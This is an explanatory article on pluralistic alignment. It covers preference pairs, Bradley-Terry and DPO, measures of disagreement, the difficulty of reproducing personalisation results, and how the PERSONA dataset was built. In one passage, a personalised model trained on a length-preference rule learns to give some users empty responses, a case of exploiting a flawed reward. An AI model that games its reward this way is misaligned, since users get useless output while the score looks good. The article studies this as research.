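# Reproducible testbeds for pluralistic alignment and the comparison of methods that learn from differing preferences

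## What is pluralistic alignment, and what does an experiment on it consist of?

Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ, instead of one average user. It is part of AI alignment, the wider effort to make such systems act according to human intentions and values. Researchers mostly study it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) supplied much of the field's vocabulary in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. They objected that the usual way of training a chatbot fits it to an average human preference and treats variation around that average as noise.

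### Training on preference pairs

A language model starts by learning to predict text from a very large collection of writing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the three stages that usually follow, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, developers train the model further on examples of good answers. Second, they have it write two responses to each of many prompts and ask people which one they prefer. Each answer gives a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one the person preferred. Third, the developers use these pairs to change the model's behaviour, which requires a formula that connects choices to numbers.

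The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which also serves to rate sports teams from match results:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both leaves the probability unchanged.

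A reward model scores a response to predict how much people will like it. In practice it is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Developers adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). They then train the chatbot by trial and error to maximise the score minus a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for drifting from the model they started with. Without the penalty, the chatbot can end up writing responses that the reward model scores unreliably, or repeating a few high-scoring ones.

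Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: the best chatbot under the penalised objective gives each response y a probability π(y) proportional to π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β), where π₀ is the starting model. Solving for the score gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores, so that term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise on the chatbot directly:

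−log σ( β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The update is larger when the model's implied scores rank the rejected response above the preferred one.

Neither procedure uses information about who made the choice. A pooled model is one trained on everyone's preferences together, with no record of who gave which.

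### One question, 100 people

Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B to one prompt, and 60 always prefer A while 40 always prefer B. A single score r fitted to the pooled comparisons has to satisfy σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6, which gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. A system that picks the response with the higher score always answers A, which pleases 60 people and disappoints the same 40 every time.

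DPO softens this only slightly when β is small. Its solution multiplies the starting model's odds of A against B by 1.5^(1/β). If the starting model was equally likely to answer A or B, the chatbot answers A 60% of the time when β is 1. When β is 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, so it answers B less than 2% of the time.

The pooled data and the fit would look the same for a population with no lasting disagreement, in which everyone wavers and picks A 60% of the time. Less obviously, A would also get 60% if 20 people always chose it and the other 80 had no preference but tossed a coin because the form obliged them to choose. The table gives the rates of disagreement for large populations with these proportions.

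| Population | Share choosing A | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split: 60% always choose A, 40% always B | 60% | 48% | 0% |
| Wavering: everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| Indifferent: 20% always choose A, 80% toss a coin | 60% | 48% | 40% |

Only the last column differs, and filling it in requires knowing who answered and asking that person again. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this more generally in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. They code a choice of A as +1 and of B as −1, and define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance between people in their average answer. τ is 0.96 in the split population, 0 in the wavering one and 0.16 in the indifferent one. Anonymous forced choices are enough to estimate the overall lean towards A but not τ, however many one collects. Repeat judgements by the same people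 are enough to estimate τ, because the last two columns of such a table always differ by τ/2. An experiment can measure how many people are indifferent only if it lets them say that they are.

Their proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent given that person's leanings. Real raters may remember their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are. The paper's experiments use only synthetic data. Other work supports the negative half of the result. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, no estimator in a broad class can consistently recover how widely preferences vary between people. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) accept that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences fit the same proportions, and aim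 only to find one that fits.

This distinction determines whether serving people separately can help. The split population has heterogeneous preferences, meaning preferences that differ systematically between people rather than varying at random within one person. Self-consistency is how often a person gives the same verdict when asked again or in another way, and it limits how well anyone can predict that person's choices. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, call the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and this limit the room for personalisation. In the split population, a pooled model predicts 60% of choices and a model that knows each person could predict all of them, so the room is 40 percentage points. In the other two populations, no model can do better than 60%, so there is no room for personalisation.

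In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that, with more than two responses and raters who see randomly chosen pairs, a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. This ranking ignores how strongly people feel. For example, if the split population is also offered a compromise C that everyone ranks in the middle, and each person values their favourite at 10, C at 9 and the remaining response at 0, then C is worth 9 on average and A only 6. The pooled model still puts A on top, because A beats each rival 60% of the time and C beats its rivals only 50% of the time on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American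 aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but may greatly harm the students who needed the information.

### Three aims, and personalisation beside them

Deciding that the 40 people matter does not settle what a model should do about them. Sorensen and colleagues define three aims.

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
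- **Steerable pluralism:** the model takes on a given perspective, such as a culture, a political school or a value, and answers in a way that follows from it.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) applies all three to the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. An Overton response sets out all three positions. A steerable model, told to put access for people with limited mobility first, argues coherently from that priority. A distributional model, asked many times, gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

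Each aim has its own problems. A badly drawn Overton window produces false balance. Steering by broad labels encourages stereotyping, and someone has to decide which perspectives are off limits. Matching proportions means repeating harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and it requires choosing a population, which is hard for a chatbot with users everywhere. A model can also match the overall proportions while misrepresenting each group. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equal groups, one of which prefers an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups is badly wrong about both but still reproduces the overall 50% exactly.

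There is some evidence that ordinary training moves models away from the distributional aim. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after alignment training on questions from international opinion surveys, using a distance that is zero when model and population answer in the same proportions. For Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51. The distance rose in nearly every other comparison too. These models are now old, but Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, again found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, reduced pluralism. The untuned models matched populations better but were less usable because they followed instructions poorly.

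Papers differ on whether personalisation, the tailoring of a model to individual users, is a form of pluralistic alignment. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as steerable pluralism, with the user's own values as the perspective. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate but related problem, because predicting one user's choices well does not show that a system represents the disagreement in a population, and a system that matches the population well may not suit a particular user. Keeping the two separate is safer in experiments, because the two claims need different evidence. Under either classification, a personalised model is one whose scores or responses depend on which user it is serving.

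### The parts of an experiment

An experiment in this field has seven parts. The right-hand column below describes an experiment that Dong and colleagues ran on summaries of Reddit posts.

| Part | What it is | In the Reddit experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The people, or simulated users, whose preferences count | The five annotators who had judged the most summaries |
| Prompts | The requests to which the model responds | Reddit posts to summarise |
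| Candidate responses | The responses that people choose between | Two summaries of each post |
| Preferences | The record of who preferred what | Choices labelled with the annotator's identity |
| Splits | The division into data for training and data for testing | Pairs for training and pairs for testing |
| Evaluator | Whoever or whatever decides which response is better in the test | The annotators, through their recorded choices |
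| Score | The number that sums up the verdicts | Share of choices predicted correctly, per annotator and on average |

The data can be split into training and test sets by pair, which tests the model on new prompts from people in the training data, or by person, which tests it on people absent from training. A method must adapt to these new users from few preferences or none. Dong and colleagues gave methods 30, 100 or 300 pairs per user to see how quickly they adapt.

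The choice of candidate responses is easy to overlook, but it limits which preferences an experiment can detect. If people choose between two long summaries, they can't reveal a preference for short ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compares this to opinion polling, where the options offered can strongly affect what a poll appears to show about a population. The evaluator may be the people themselves, a reward model, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that decides which of several responses is best. The choice of score also matters, because one method may do better on average across users while another does better for the worst-served user.

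### Rerunning and repeating

People use "reproduction" for two different checks. One is to rerun the original code on the original data and see whether the same numbers come out. The other is to collect new judgements from new people and see whether the conclusion holds. The US National Academies call the first reproducibility and the second replicability. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, used the words the other way round until it swapped them, according to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023), so older papers may use them in the opposite sense.

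A successful rerun reproduces any error or bias in the code or data, as *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) points out, so it does not prove the result is correct. Rerunning the analysis of the 100 people above will always show A winning by 60 to 40, but if a new sample of 100 is drawn from the same population, the number choosing A will fall outside the range from 50 to 70 about one time in twenty. Calling back the original 100 people would not quite restore the experiment either, because people change over time, an observation that *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) takes from social science.

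### Cohen's kappa

Both checks, and any use of an LLM judge in place of a person, raise the question of how far two sets of verdicts agree. The plain percentage flatters, because two judges who choose at random still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate that chance would produce, given how often each judge picks each option. Suppose a person and an LLM judge both go through the same 100 pairs. They both pick the first response in 40 pairs and both pick the second in 30, so pₒ = 0.70. The person picks the first response 60 times in all and the LLM judge 50 times, so pₑ = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. By the customary labels, 0.4 counts as "fair", though these labels rest on convention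 more than evidence.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement is larger when both judges' choices are lopsided. If both pick the first response 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance alone, so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of zero.

Kappa can also compare the first and second answers of one group of people asked twice. The three populations in the earlier table all divide 60 to 40 each time they are asked, but kappa is 1 for the split population, 0 for the wavering one and about 0.17 for the indifferent one.

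## Why are the results hard to repeat, and what must a shared testbed fix?

Published results in this field rarely use the same population, prompts and scoring, so a reader can't tell whether a higher number comes from a better method or an easier test. The accuracy reported for variational preference learning (VPL), which infers a compact description of each user from a few of their choices, varies widely between tests. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced VPL, reported that it predicted 100% of the choices of two simulated users with different tastes in pets, but 61% of the choices of four simulated users who valued different qualities in an answer.

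Three other teams then compared VPL with their own methods, but no two measured the same thing, so their results don't conflict. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) found that VPL predicted between 55% and 58% of real people's choices. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) found that its responses beat those of an unpersonalised model 67% of the time, according to an LLM judge. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) reported 80% for VPL after 20 answers from each new user, but calls that figure a win rate in one place and AUC, a measure of how well scores separate preferred responses from rejected ones, in another.

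The table below shows how six methods were first tested. Besides the methods from the four teams above, it includes P-RLHF, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, and the method Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) presented in *PAL*. Two sources of human data appear more than once. PRISM holds 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the responses. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models.

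| Method | Data | Whose preferences | Model trained or prompted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL (Poddar and colleagues) | Pets; UltraFeedback-P | 2 simulated users; 2 or 4 simulated users | GPT-2, Llama-2-7B | Choices predicted |
| P-RLHF (Li and colleagues) | Reddit summaries; P-SOUPS; PRISM | 10 annotators with invented length preferences; 6 simulated users; PRISM participants, 20 of them in the main test | GPT-J 6B; Tulu-7B; Llama-3-8B | Response length; win rate by GPT-4; win rate by GPT-4o |
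| PAL (Chen and colleagues) | Reddit summaries; Pick-a-Pic images; Persona | People; people; partly simulated users | Small neural network | Choices predicted |
| PReF (Shenfeld and colleagues) | Attributes; PRISM profiles | 84 simulated users; 1,500 simulated users | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | AUC; win rate by LLM judge |
| SynthesizeMe (Ryan and colleagues) | Chatbot Arena; PRISM | 131 people; 723 people | Llama 3 models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters | Choices predicted |
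| FSPO (Singh and colleagues) | Reviews; ELIX; Roleplay | Simulated users, up to 1,500 | Llama 3.2 3B | Win rate by LLM judge |

The "Persona" data in the PAL row are unrelated to the PERSONA testbed, despite the similar name. Group preference optimisation (GPO), another common baseline, was first applied to multiple-choice questions, as Singh and colleagues point out, so its original results don't cover written responses.

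### New models write new responses

Recorded preferences cover only the responses that people saw at the time, so nobody in the data has judged the answers a newly trained model writes. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) note in *LoRe* that researchers can't ask the original users for new labels, so they turn to automatic evaluators. These are usually built from pooled preferences and tend to favour the majority's taste. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) give much the same reason in *PERSONA* for building a simulated population even though PRISM already existed.

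A team can recruit fresh raters, but the next team can't reuse them. Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, to judge 30 prompts each. The system learned each person's preferences from the first 15 answers and was tested on the other 15. Personalised responses won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. Singh and colleagues recruited 50 people from several continents through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and their method won 68% of comparisons over 11 questions. These percentages can't show which method is better, because the opponent was GPT-4o in one study and the far smaller Llama 3.2 3B in the other.

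One solution is to use the same candidate responses for every method. The testbed stores them with each user's preferences, and each method predicts which response each user chose. Anyone can rerun this test without recruiting new raters. But it only measures prediction, and Castricato and colleagues warn that a model that predicts choices well does not necessarily write responses that suit the user.

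An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that tests on stored responses can miss what a model does when it generates its own. They replaced the real choices of ten annotators of Reddit summaries with a rule under which seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. After training, the personalised model gave those three users empty responses. An empty response is ideal under the rule because nothing is shorter, but the training data contained none. A test on stored pairs would have shown only that the model had learned to prefer short summaries.

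The alternative is a reusable evaluator, a program that later teams can give a user, a prompt and two new responses, and that returns a verdict. It can be applied to responses nobody foresaw, but its verdicts on them can be badly wrong. In this experiment the evaluator in effect just counted words, and it would give an empty response full marks.

A large stored pool of candidates falls between the two. Twenty responses to a prompt make 190 possible pairs. If the testbed stores verdicts on all of them, it can score the response each method picks for each user without new calls to the evaluator. Shenfeld and colleagues used this kind of selection with their volunteers because they could not retrain GPT-4o. They generated many revisions of each answer and showed the one their reward model ranked highest. A pool tests a method's choices more widely than single pairs do, but it can't score a response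 that isn't in it.

### Each group builds its own users

Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, built a population for one paper. Their method, PReF, treats preferences as a grid with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, and looks for a few patterns that explain the whole grid. This works only if different users judge the same pairs. PRISM's participants held their own conversations, so their rows had no columns in common. The team therefore used GPT-4o to simulate the participants, in four steps.

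1. They took the profiles of 1,500 participants, which cover demographics, values in the person's own words, and ratings of how much qualities such as creativity and factuality matter to them.
2. They filtered PRISM's prompts for controversial ones, which left 2,262.
3. For each prompt they took an existing response, drew a participant at random, and had another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, revise the response to suit that person. The original and the revision made a pair.
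4. For each pair they drew 50 participants, gave GPT-4o each profile in turn, and asked which response that person would prefer.

The team collected 50 verdicts on each of 2,262 pairs, or 113,100 in total, which it rounds to 110,000. A full grid would need about 3.4 million verdicts, so the team filled about 3% of it.

Other teams used PRISM in different ways. Castricato and colleagues took only the prompts and invented the users. They dropped prompts that had no question mark or fewer than five words, asked GPT-4 which of the rest were controversial, and kept 3,868. Ryan and colleagues kept real participants' choices, but only from 723 people and only on pairs of responses that divided a panel of five LLM judges. Li and colleagues trained on real choices without filtering them this way. A result "on PRISM" may therefore concern what participants chose, a difficult subset of what they chose,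 or what GPT-4o guessed they would choose.

Filtering alone can determine how useful personalisation looks. In the pets data of Poddar and colleagues, two simulated users agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree about the middle two. A pooled model predicted 95% of choices on the full data but only 63% on the pairs where the users disagreed. VPL predicted 100% of both. Removing the pairs on which the users agreed therefore raised VPL's advantage from 5 percentage points to 37.

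Changes to the users' profiles also matter. Singh and colleagues found that their first personas were too vague for a model to judge consistently. A persona with no stated diet, for example, might prefer a vegan cake in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. They had a model add details to each persona until the persona's choices became stable. They measured the remaining uncertainty as entropy, which for a choice between two options runs from 0, when the answer is always the same, to 0.69, when both answers are equally likely. Entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.13, roughly equivalent to going from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split. They also regenerated data when users disagreed too much.

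A shared testbed therefore has to release the population itself, not just a description of how to build one. The release should include the profiles, prompts, responses, individual preferences and filtering code, with a version number that changes whenever any of them does. Descriptions are also prone to errors. Shenfeld and colleagues give about 3,000 prompts in the body of their paper and 2,262 in its appendix, and readers would need the data file to tell what a given experiment used.

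### People answer different prompts

When people write their own prompts, the topic is often correlated with who is asking. Suppose older users prefer long answers and students prefer short ones. Suppose also that older users ask 90% of the questions about pensions and students ask 90% of those about exams. A pooled model can learn to prefer long answers about pensions and short ones about exams. It will predict 90% of choices correctly and look well personalised, even though it has no information about the user beyond the prompt. If each topic's questions instead come equally from both groups, its accuracy falls to 50%.

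Castricato and colleagues drew prompts and personas independently because they feared that a model trained on the natural mixture of the two would learn which group tends to raise a topic and adopt that group's opinions.

A shared testbed needs many people to judge the same items. In the smaller of Shenfeld and colleagues' two datasets, Attributes, 84 simulated users all judge the same 100 pairs, so any two users can be compared on every item. In the larger one, each user judges about 75 of 2,262 pairs, and two users share only about 2.5 pairs on average. This dataset can show how a population divides over a pair, but the overlap is far too small to tell whether two particular users have similar tastes. Adding a block of prompts that everyone judges would solve this problem. The size of the block depends on sampling error.

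A fully crossed design requires people to judge answers to questions they would never ask. A 20-year-old's opinion of retirement advice may be consistent but still be a poor measure of how well a chatbot serves that person. Singh and colleagues mixed general questions with questions tied to a trait, such as retirement for older personas. That is more realistic, but the trait-specific questions again make it hard to tell whether differences come from the person or the topic. A testbed can include both kinds of question if it labels them and reports their scores separately.

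### The judge changes or disappears

Simulated users remove the need to call people back only while the model that plays them stays available. Castricato and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write responses and to judge them, partly so that later models would be judged by the same preferences that had produced the data. A later team can do this only if OpenAI still offers the same version, and OpenAI has issued several dated versions under the names GPT-4 and GPT-4o and retires old ones over time. Shenfeld and colleagues identify their simulator only as GPT-4o, called through OpenAI's interface. Without a date, other teams can't check whether that version is still available. A team that calls the current GPT-4o may get a different judge without noticing.

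Ryan and colleagues give some idea of how much a change of judge matters. They asked several models to guess which of two answers a Chatbot Arena visitor had preferred, with no information about the visitor. Llama 3.2 3B was right 54% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68%. Successive versions of the same product also differed, with Gemini 2.0 Flash scoring 63% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 67%, though the Gemini figures come from single runs, so part of that gap may be chance. Small shifts matter when methods are close. A new judge that reverses 10% of the old one's verdicts can move a win rate by up to 10 points, while PReF led VPL by 3 points after ten answers from each user.

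Using an open-weight judge solves the problem of withdrawal, because anyone can download and keep the model's files. The testbed should specify the exact files, the instructions given to the judge, the sampling settings and the software version, since each can alter a verdict. It should also store every output, so that researchers can rescore fixed candidates even if nobody can run the judge any more. They would still need the judge itself to score new responses.

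A shared testbed needs to store the raw outputs of LLM judges. These judges can favour whichever response comes first, so Shenfeld and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both show each pair in both orders. When the verdict changes with the order, Shenfeld and colleagues record half a preference for each response, while Singh and colleagues discard the pair. The same judge therefore produces different datasets under the two rules, and a later team with the raw outputs could apply either one.

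Open-weight models may be worse at role-playing users, and Castricato and colleagues chose GPT-4 partly for its skill at role-play. A testbed that began with a commercial judge can still move to an open one. Its maintainers would run both judges on the same pairs while both are available, publish the agreement between them as Cohen's kappa, and assign the new judge's results to a new version of the testbed.

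### The splits differ

Shenfeld and colleagues split their data both by prompt and by person, which gives four parts.

| | Prompts used in training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Users in training | Training set | Validation set |
| New users | Calibration set, from which the method learns each new user's preferences | Test set |

They split users 80–20 and, separately, pairs 80–20, so the test set gets only about 4% of the verdicts. In their larger dataset, that is roughly 4,500 verdicts, or about 15 for each new user, with another 60 per user available for calibration.

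Other papers separate known users from new ones differently. Poddar and colleagues had two to four simulated users in each language experiment, so identifying a user meant working out which of a few known types had answered. Li and colleagues combined ten users from the training data and ten new ones in a single win rate over 76 samples, so a method that served known users well and new ones badly could still have scored well.

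A testbed should publish the identifier of every user and prompt in each part of its data split, because the proportions alone are not enough to reproduce the split. Ryan and colleagues describe theirs as 40% of users for training, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. Their PRISM counts fit this closely, but for Chatbot Arena they list 23, 19 and 89 users, which is 18%, 15% and 68%.

A shared testbed should also keep related comparisons together. PRISM's participants rated several responses at each turn of a conversation, and Ryan and colleagues turn these ratings into all possible pairs, so four responses give six pairs. If a method learns in training that a user rated A above B and B above C, it can infer that the user rated A above C, so testing it on that pair doesn't show whether it can predict new preferences. Assigning each conversation entirely to either the training or the test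 data prevents this.

### Consent, privacy and licences

These data are harder to share because they must record who gave each preference. Deleting the identifiers would protect people but would turn the data back into pooled preferences. Dong and colleagues mention collections scraped from Reddit and Twitter that researchers cannot release because of privacy concerns. No one outside the original team can repeat results on such data.

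Simulating people's choices doesn't remove the problem if the profiles are real. Shenfeld and colleagues print an example PRISM profile that gives one participant's age band, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, marital and employment status, countries of birth and residence, and personal statement of values. It contains no name, but a combination that specific could fit very few people. Someone who agreed to rate chatbot responses may also not have expected a language model to answer controversial questions they never saw in their place.

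Singh and colleagues argue that their human study needed no formal ethics approval under US rules because it collected no identifying information, took place once and asked harmless questions like those a recommendation service might ask. That reasoning suits a single session about travel or cooking, but it is harder to apply to a testbed that keeps each person's answers about politics or religion under one identifier for years and calls some people back to measure their self-consistency. Consent for such a testbed should cover publication, simulation, further contact and what happens when someone withdraws. Removing a person changes the population, so the testbed needs a new version, and nobody can then fully reproduce results from the old one.

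Licences can prevent reuse even when the data raise no privacy problem. PERSONA combines US census records, prompts written by PRISM's participants and responses written by GPT-4. Each may come under different terms, and providers of commercial models commonly restrict the use of their output to train competing models. A testbed meant for training as well as testing needs permission that covers every part.

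### Leakage and hidden tests

Public test data can end up in the training data of later models. Ryan and colleagues tested whether LLM judges predict a user's choices better when given a description of that user, which their method writes from the user's past choices. The judges did better in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were the two Gemini 2.5 models on Chatbot Arena, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68% without the description and 66% with it. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have tuned these models on the public Chatbot Arena data. The evidence is weak because the gap is under two points and comes from single runs, so it could be noise, but nobody outside Google can rule out the explanation.

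The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks are a precedent for keeping a test hidden. In a shared task, organisers release common training data, withhold the test labels and score every team's predictions in the same way. The first ran in 2021 at SemEval, a regular series of language-processing competitions, and others followed in 2023 and 2025. The data include separate labels from several annotators on questions such as whether a post is offensive, and teams predict how the annotators' labels were split. In 2025 they also predicted individual annotators' labels.

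Those tasks use fixed texts and labels, so the organisers only have to keep a file private. But in a testbed with simulated users and a public judge, anyone who has a test user's profile, the prompt and the responses can use the judge to regenerate the hidden preferences in an afternoon. The organisers would also have to keep the test users' profiles private and run the judge themselves on the responses that teams submit.

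## How does PERSONA fix a population and its preferences?

PERSONA consists of 1,586 personas of invented Americans and 317,200 preference pairs. Castricato and colleagues at the AI company SynthLabs and Stanford University released it in July 2024 and published it in January 2025 at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. Later teams can train and test a method on the stored pairs, or have GPT-4 play the same personas and judge new responses.

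### Building the personas

PERSONA's population is meant to resemble that of the United States, so the team started from US Census Bureau microdata, the anonymised answers of individual respondents to the American Community Survey. Microdata show which attributes occur together, whereas ordinary census tables mostly give one attribute at a time. If 20% of a population is under 18 and 20% is retired, a program that draws age and employment separately will make 4% of its personas retired children. The team built each persona from the microdata in four steps.

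1. They sampled attributes such as age, ancestry, education, occupation and income from the microdata.
2. They asked GPT-4 whether the resulting profile was consistent. GPT-4 rejected about 8.5% of profiles, and the team drew again.
3. They added a personality. A program set the persona's level on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), using probabilities from an established psychological questionnaire. Core values, quirks and mannerisms came from a hand-picked list.
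4. GPT-4 filled in open-ended details, such as the persona's lifestyle.

A profile has up to 33 attributes. One of the two examples in the paper is a 73-year-old retired manager who was born in the Philippines, has an income of $178,900, votes Democrat and likes gardening. The other is a ten-year-old girl in third grade who hums while she concentrates. Her profile lists her as too young to have political views. But PERSONA assigns its prompts, which are controversial questions, to personas at random, so she gets the same kinds of question as the adults.

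The 8.5% rejection rate is a little puzzling, because a complete survey record describes a real person and should rarely contradict itself. Either the program combined attributes that did not belong together, or GPT-4 rejected profiles of unusual but real people. The second would be a problem for a testbed meant to represent minorities, and Castricato and colleagues do not describe the rejected profiles. *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a later benchmark that built its personas from 20 real user profiles, used human annotators for this check.

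Castricato and colleagues compared the finished population with census figures and found a close match. However, the American Community Survey doesn't ask about religion or politics, so those attributes must have come from elsewhere, and the comparison can't show whether they are realistic. Religion and politics probably matter more than most other attributes when the questions are controversial.

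PERSONA still defines its population more clearly than most similar work. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of 63 studies that used synthetic personas, found that 43% targeted a "general population" and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative.

### Making the preference pairs

PERSONA keeps 3,868 of the 8,011 questions in PRISM as its prompts. It puts 3,000 in a training pool and holds out the other 868, which have a similar spread of topics.

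Developers usually get candidate responses by sampling several from the same model. Castricato and colleagues expected this to produce too little variety, because the strong models available had already had alignment training. They instead used direct principle feedback, in which a model revises its own answer to follow an instruction.

1. They drew a persona and a prompt independently, so that the topic would give no clue to the user.
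2. GPT-4 answered the prompt without seeing the persona. The team treated this as an answer for the "representative" user.
3. GPT-4 then received the persona and criticised the answer from that persona's point of view.
4. GPT-4 rewrote the answer to suit the persona, with instructions to be subtle and not to mention the persona's attributes.
5. The team labelled the rewrite as preferred and the original as rejected.

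In this procedure, the label records an assumption that each persona prefers the response written for it, rather than a choice made by a person or a simulated user.

Every persona has 200 pairs, each on a different prompt.

| Pairs per persona | Source of prompts | Total for 1,586 personas |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for training | Training pool | 158,600 |
| 50 for testing | Training pool | 79,300 |
| 50 for testing | Held-out prompts | 79,300 |
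| 200 | | 317,200 |

The first set of test pairs uses prompts that are new to the persona but not to the method. With 158,600 training pairs spread over 3,000 prompts, each prompt appears in training about 53 times with other personas. Only the second set tests a method on unfamiliar prompts. Both sets use personas from the training data, so neither measures how well a method adapts to new users.

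PRISM's participants compared models of different sizes, so they may often have preferred a response because a better model wrote it. PERSONA removes that difference by having GPT-4 write both responses in every pair. The two responses still aren't equal, because only the rewrite has had a round of criticism and revision, and some rewrites may be better answers for anyone.

### No two personas judge the same pair

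Each prompt in the training pool goes to about 79 personas, counting both training and test pairs, and each persona gets its own rewrite. The data therefore don't show two personas choosing between the same two responses, so they can't show two personas disagreeing about them. If the 100 people in the earlier example, who split 60 to 40 between A and B, were PERSONA users, each would have a separate response labelled as their favourite.

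PERSONA is an odd source of evidence about differing preferences. Its personas were designed to differ, but their differences appear only in the wording of the rewrites. Researchers cannot use the stored labels to calculate how a population divides over a response or how similar two users' tastes are.

Shenfeld and colleagues changed this part of the procedure when they adapted it to PRISM's participants. They simulated 50 verdicts on each pair instead of assigning one label. This takes far more computation, but the verdicts are choices and can differ from one another.

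### What the checks establish

Castricato and colleagues first tested the labels by having GPT-4 play the personas and choose between the two responses. It picked the rewrite 96% of the time. If that rate holds for all 317,200 labels, GPT-4 would disagree with about 12,700 of them, which is a tolerable amount of noise.

The figure is weak evidence that the labels are right, because GPT-4 both wrote the rewrites and acted as the judge, using the same idea of what each persona wanted. If GPT-4 wrongly believes that retired managers want cautious financial advice, it will write cautious rewrites for them and then prefer those rewrites when it plays them. The team also used GPT-4 to filter the profiles, fill in their details and select the controversial prompts, so a mistaken belief about some group could affect every stage.

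In a second check, the team tested whether any single attribute dominates the verdicts. For each attribute, they built 40 small personas with three other attributes, then made a copy of each with the attribute added. A model judged answers to 20 questions as both versions of each persona, and the team measured the agreement between the two sets of verdicts with Cohen's kappa. A low kappa would mean that adding the attribute had changed many verdicts. No attribute stood out as dominant.

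This is somewhat reassuring, but personas with three or four attributes may behave differently from full profiles. Kappa also falls if the judge is inconsistent when given the same persona. Separating the two effects would require running the same persona twice and using that kappa as a baseline, but the description of the experiment includes no such run.

The third check compared the answers of people and language models playing the same personas. The team recruited 80 participants through Prolific and gave each of them one of 20 personas, so that four people played each persona. Participants answered ten questions by picking the response their persona would prefer. They had to justify their choices, and better reasoning earned a larger bonus. For the comparison, the team used the majority answer of three participants per persona and kept the fourth as a spare.

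For GPT-4, kappa was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. If each judge picks the first response half the time, this means they agree on 80% to 90% of questions. With only ten questions per persona, one changed answer moves kappa by 0.2, so the values for individual personas are rough.

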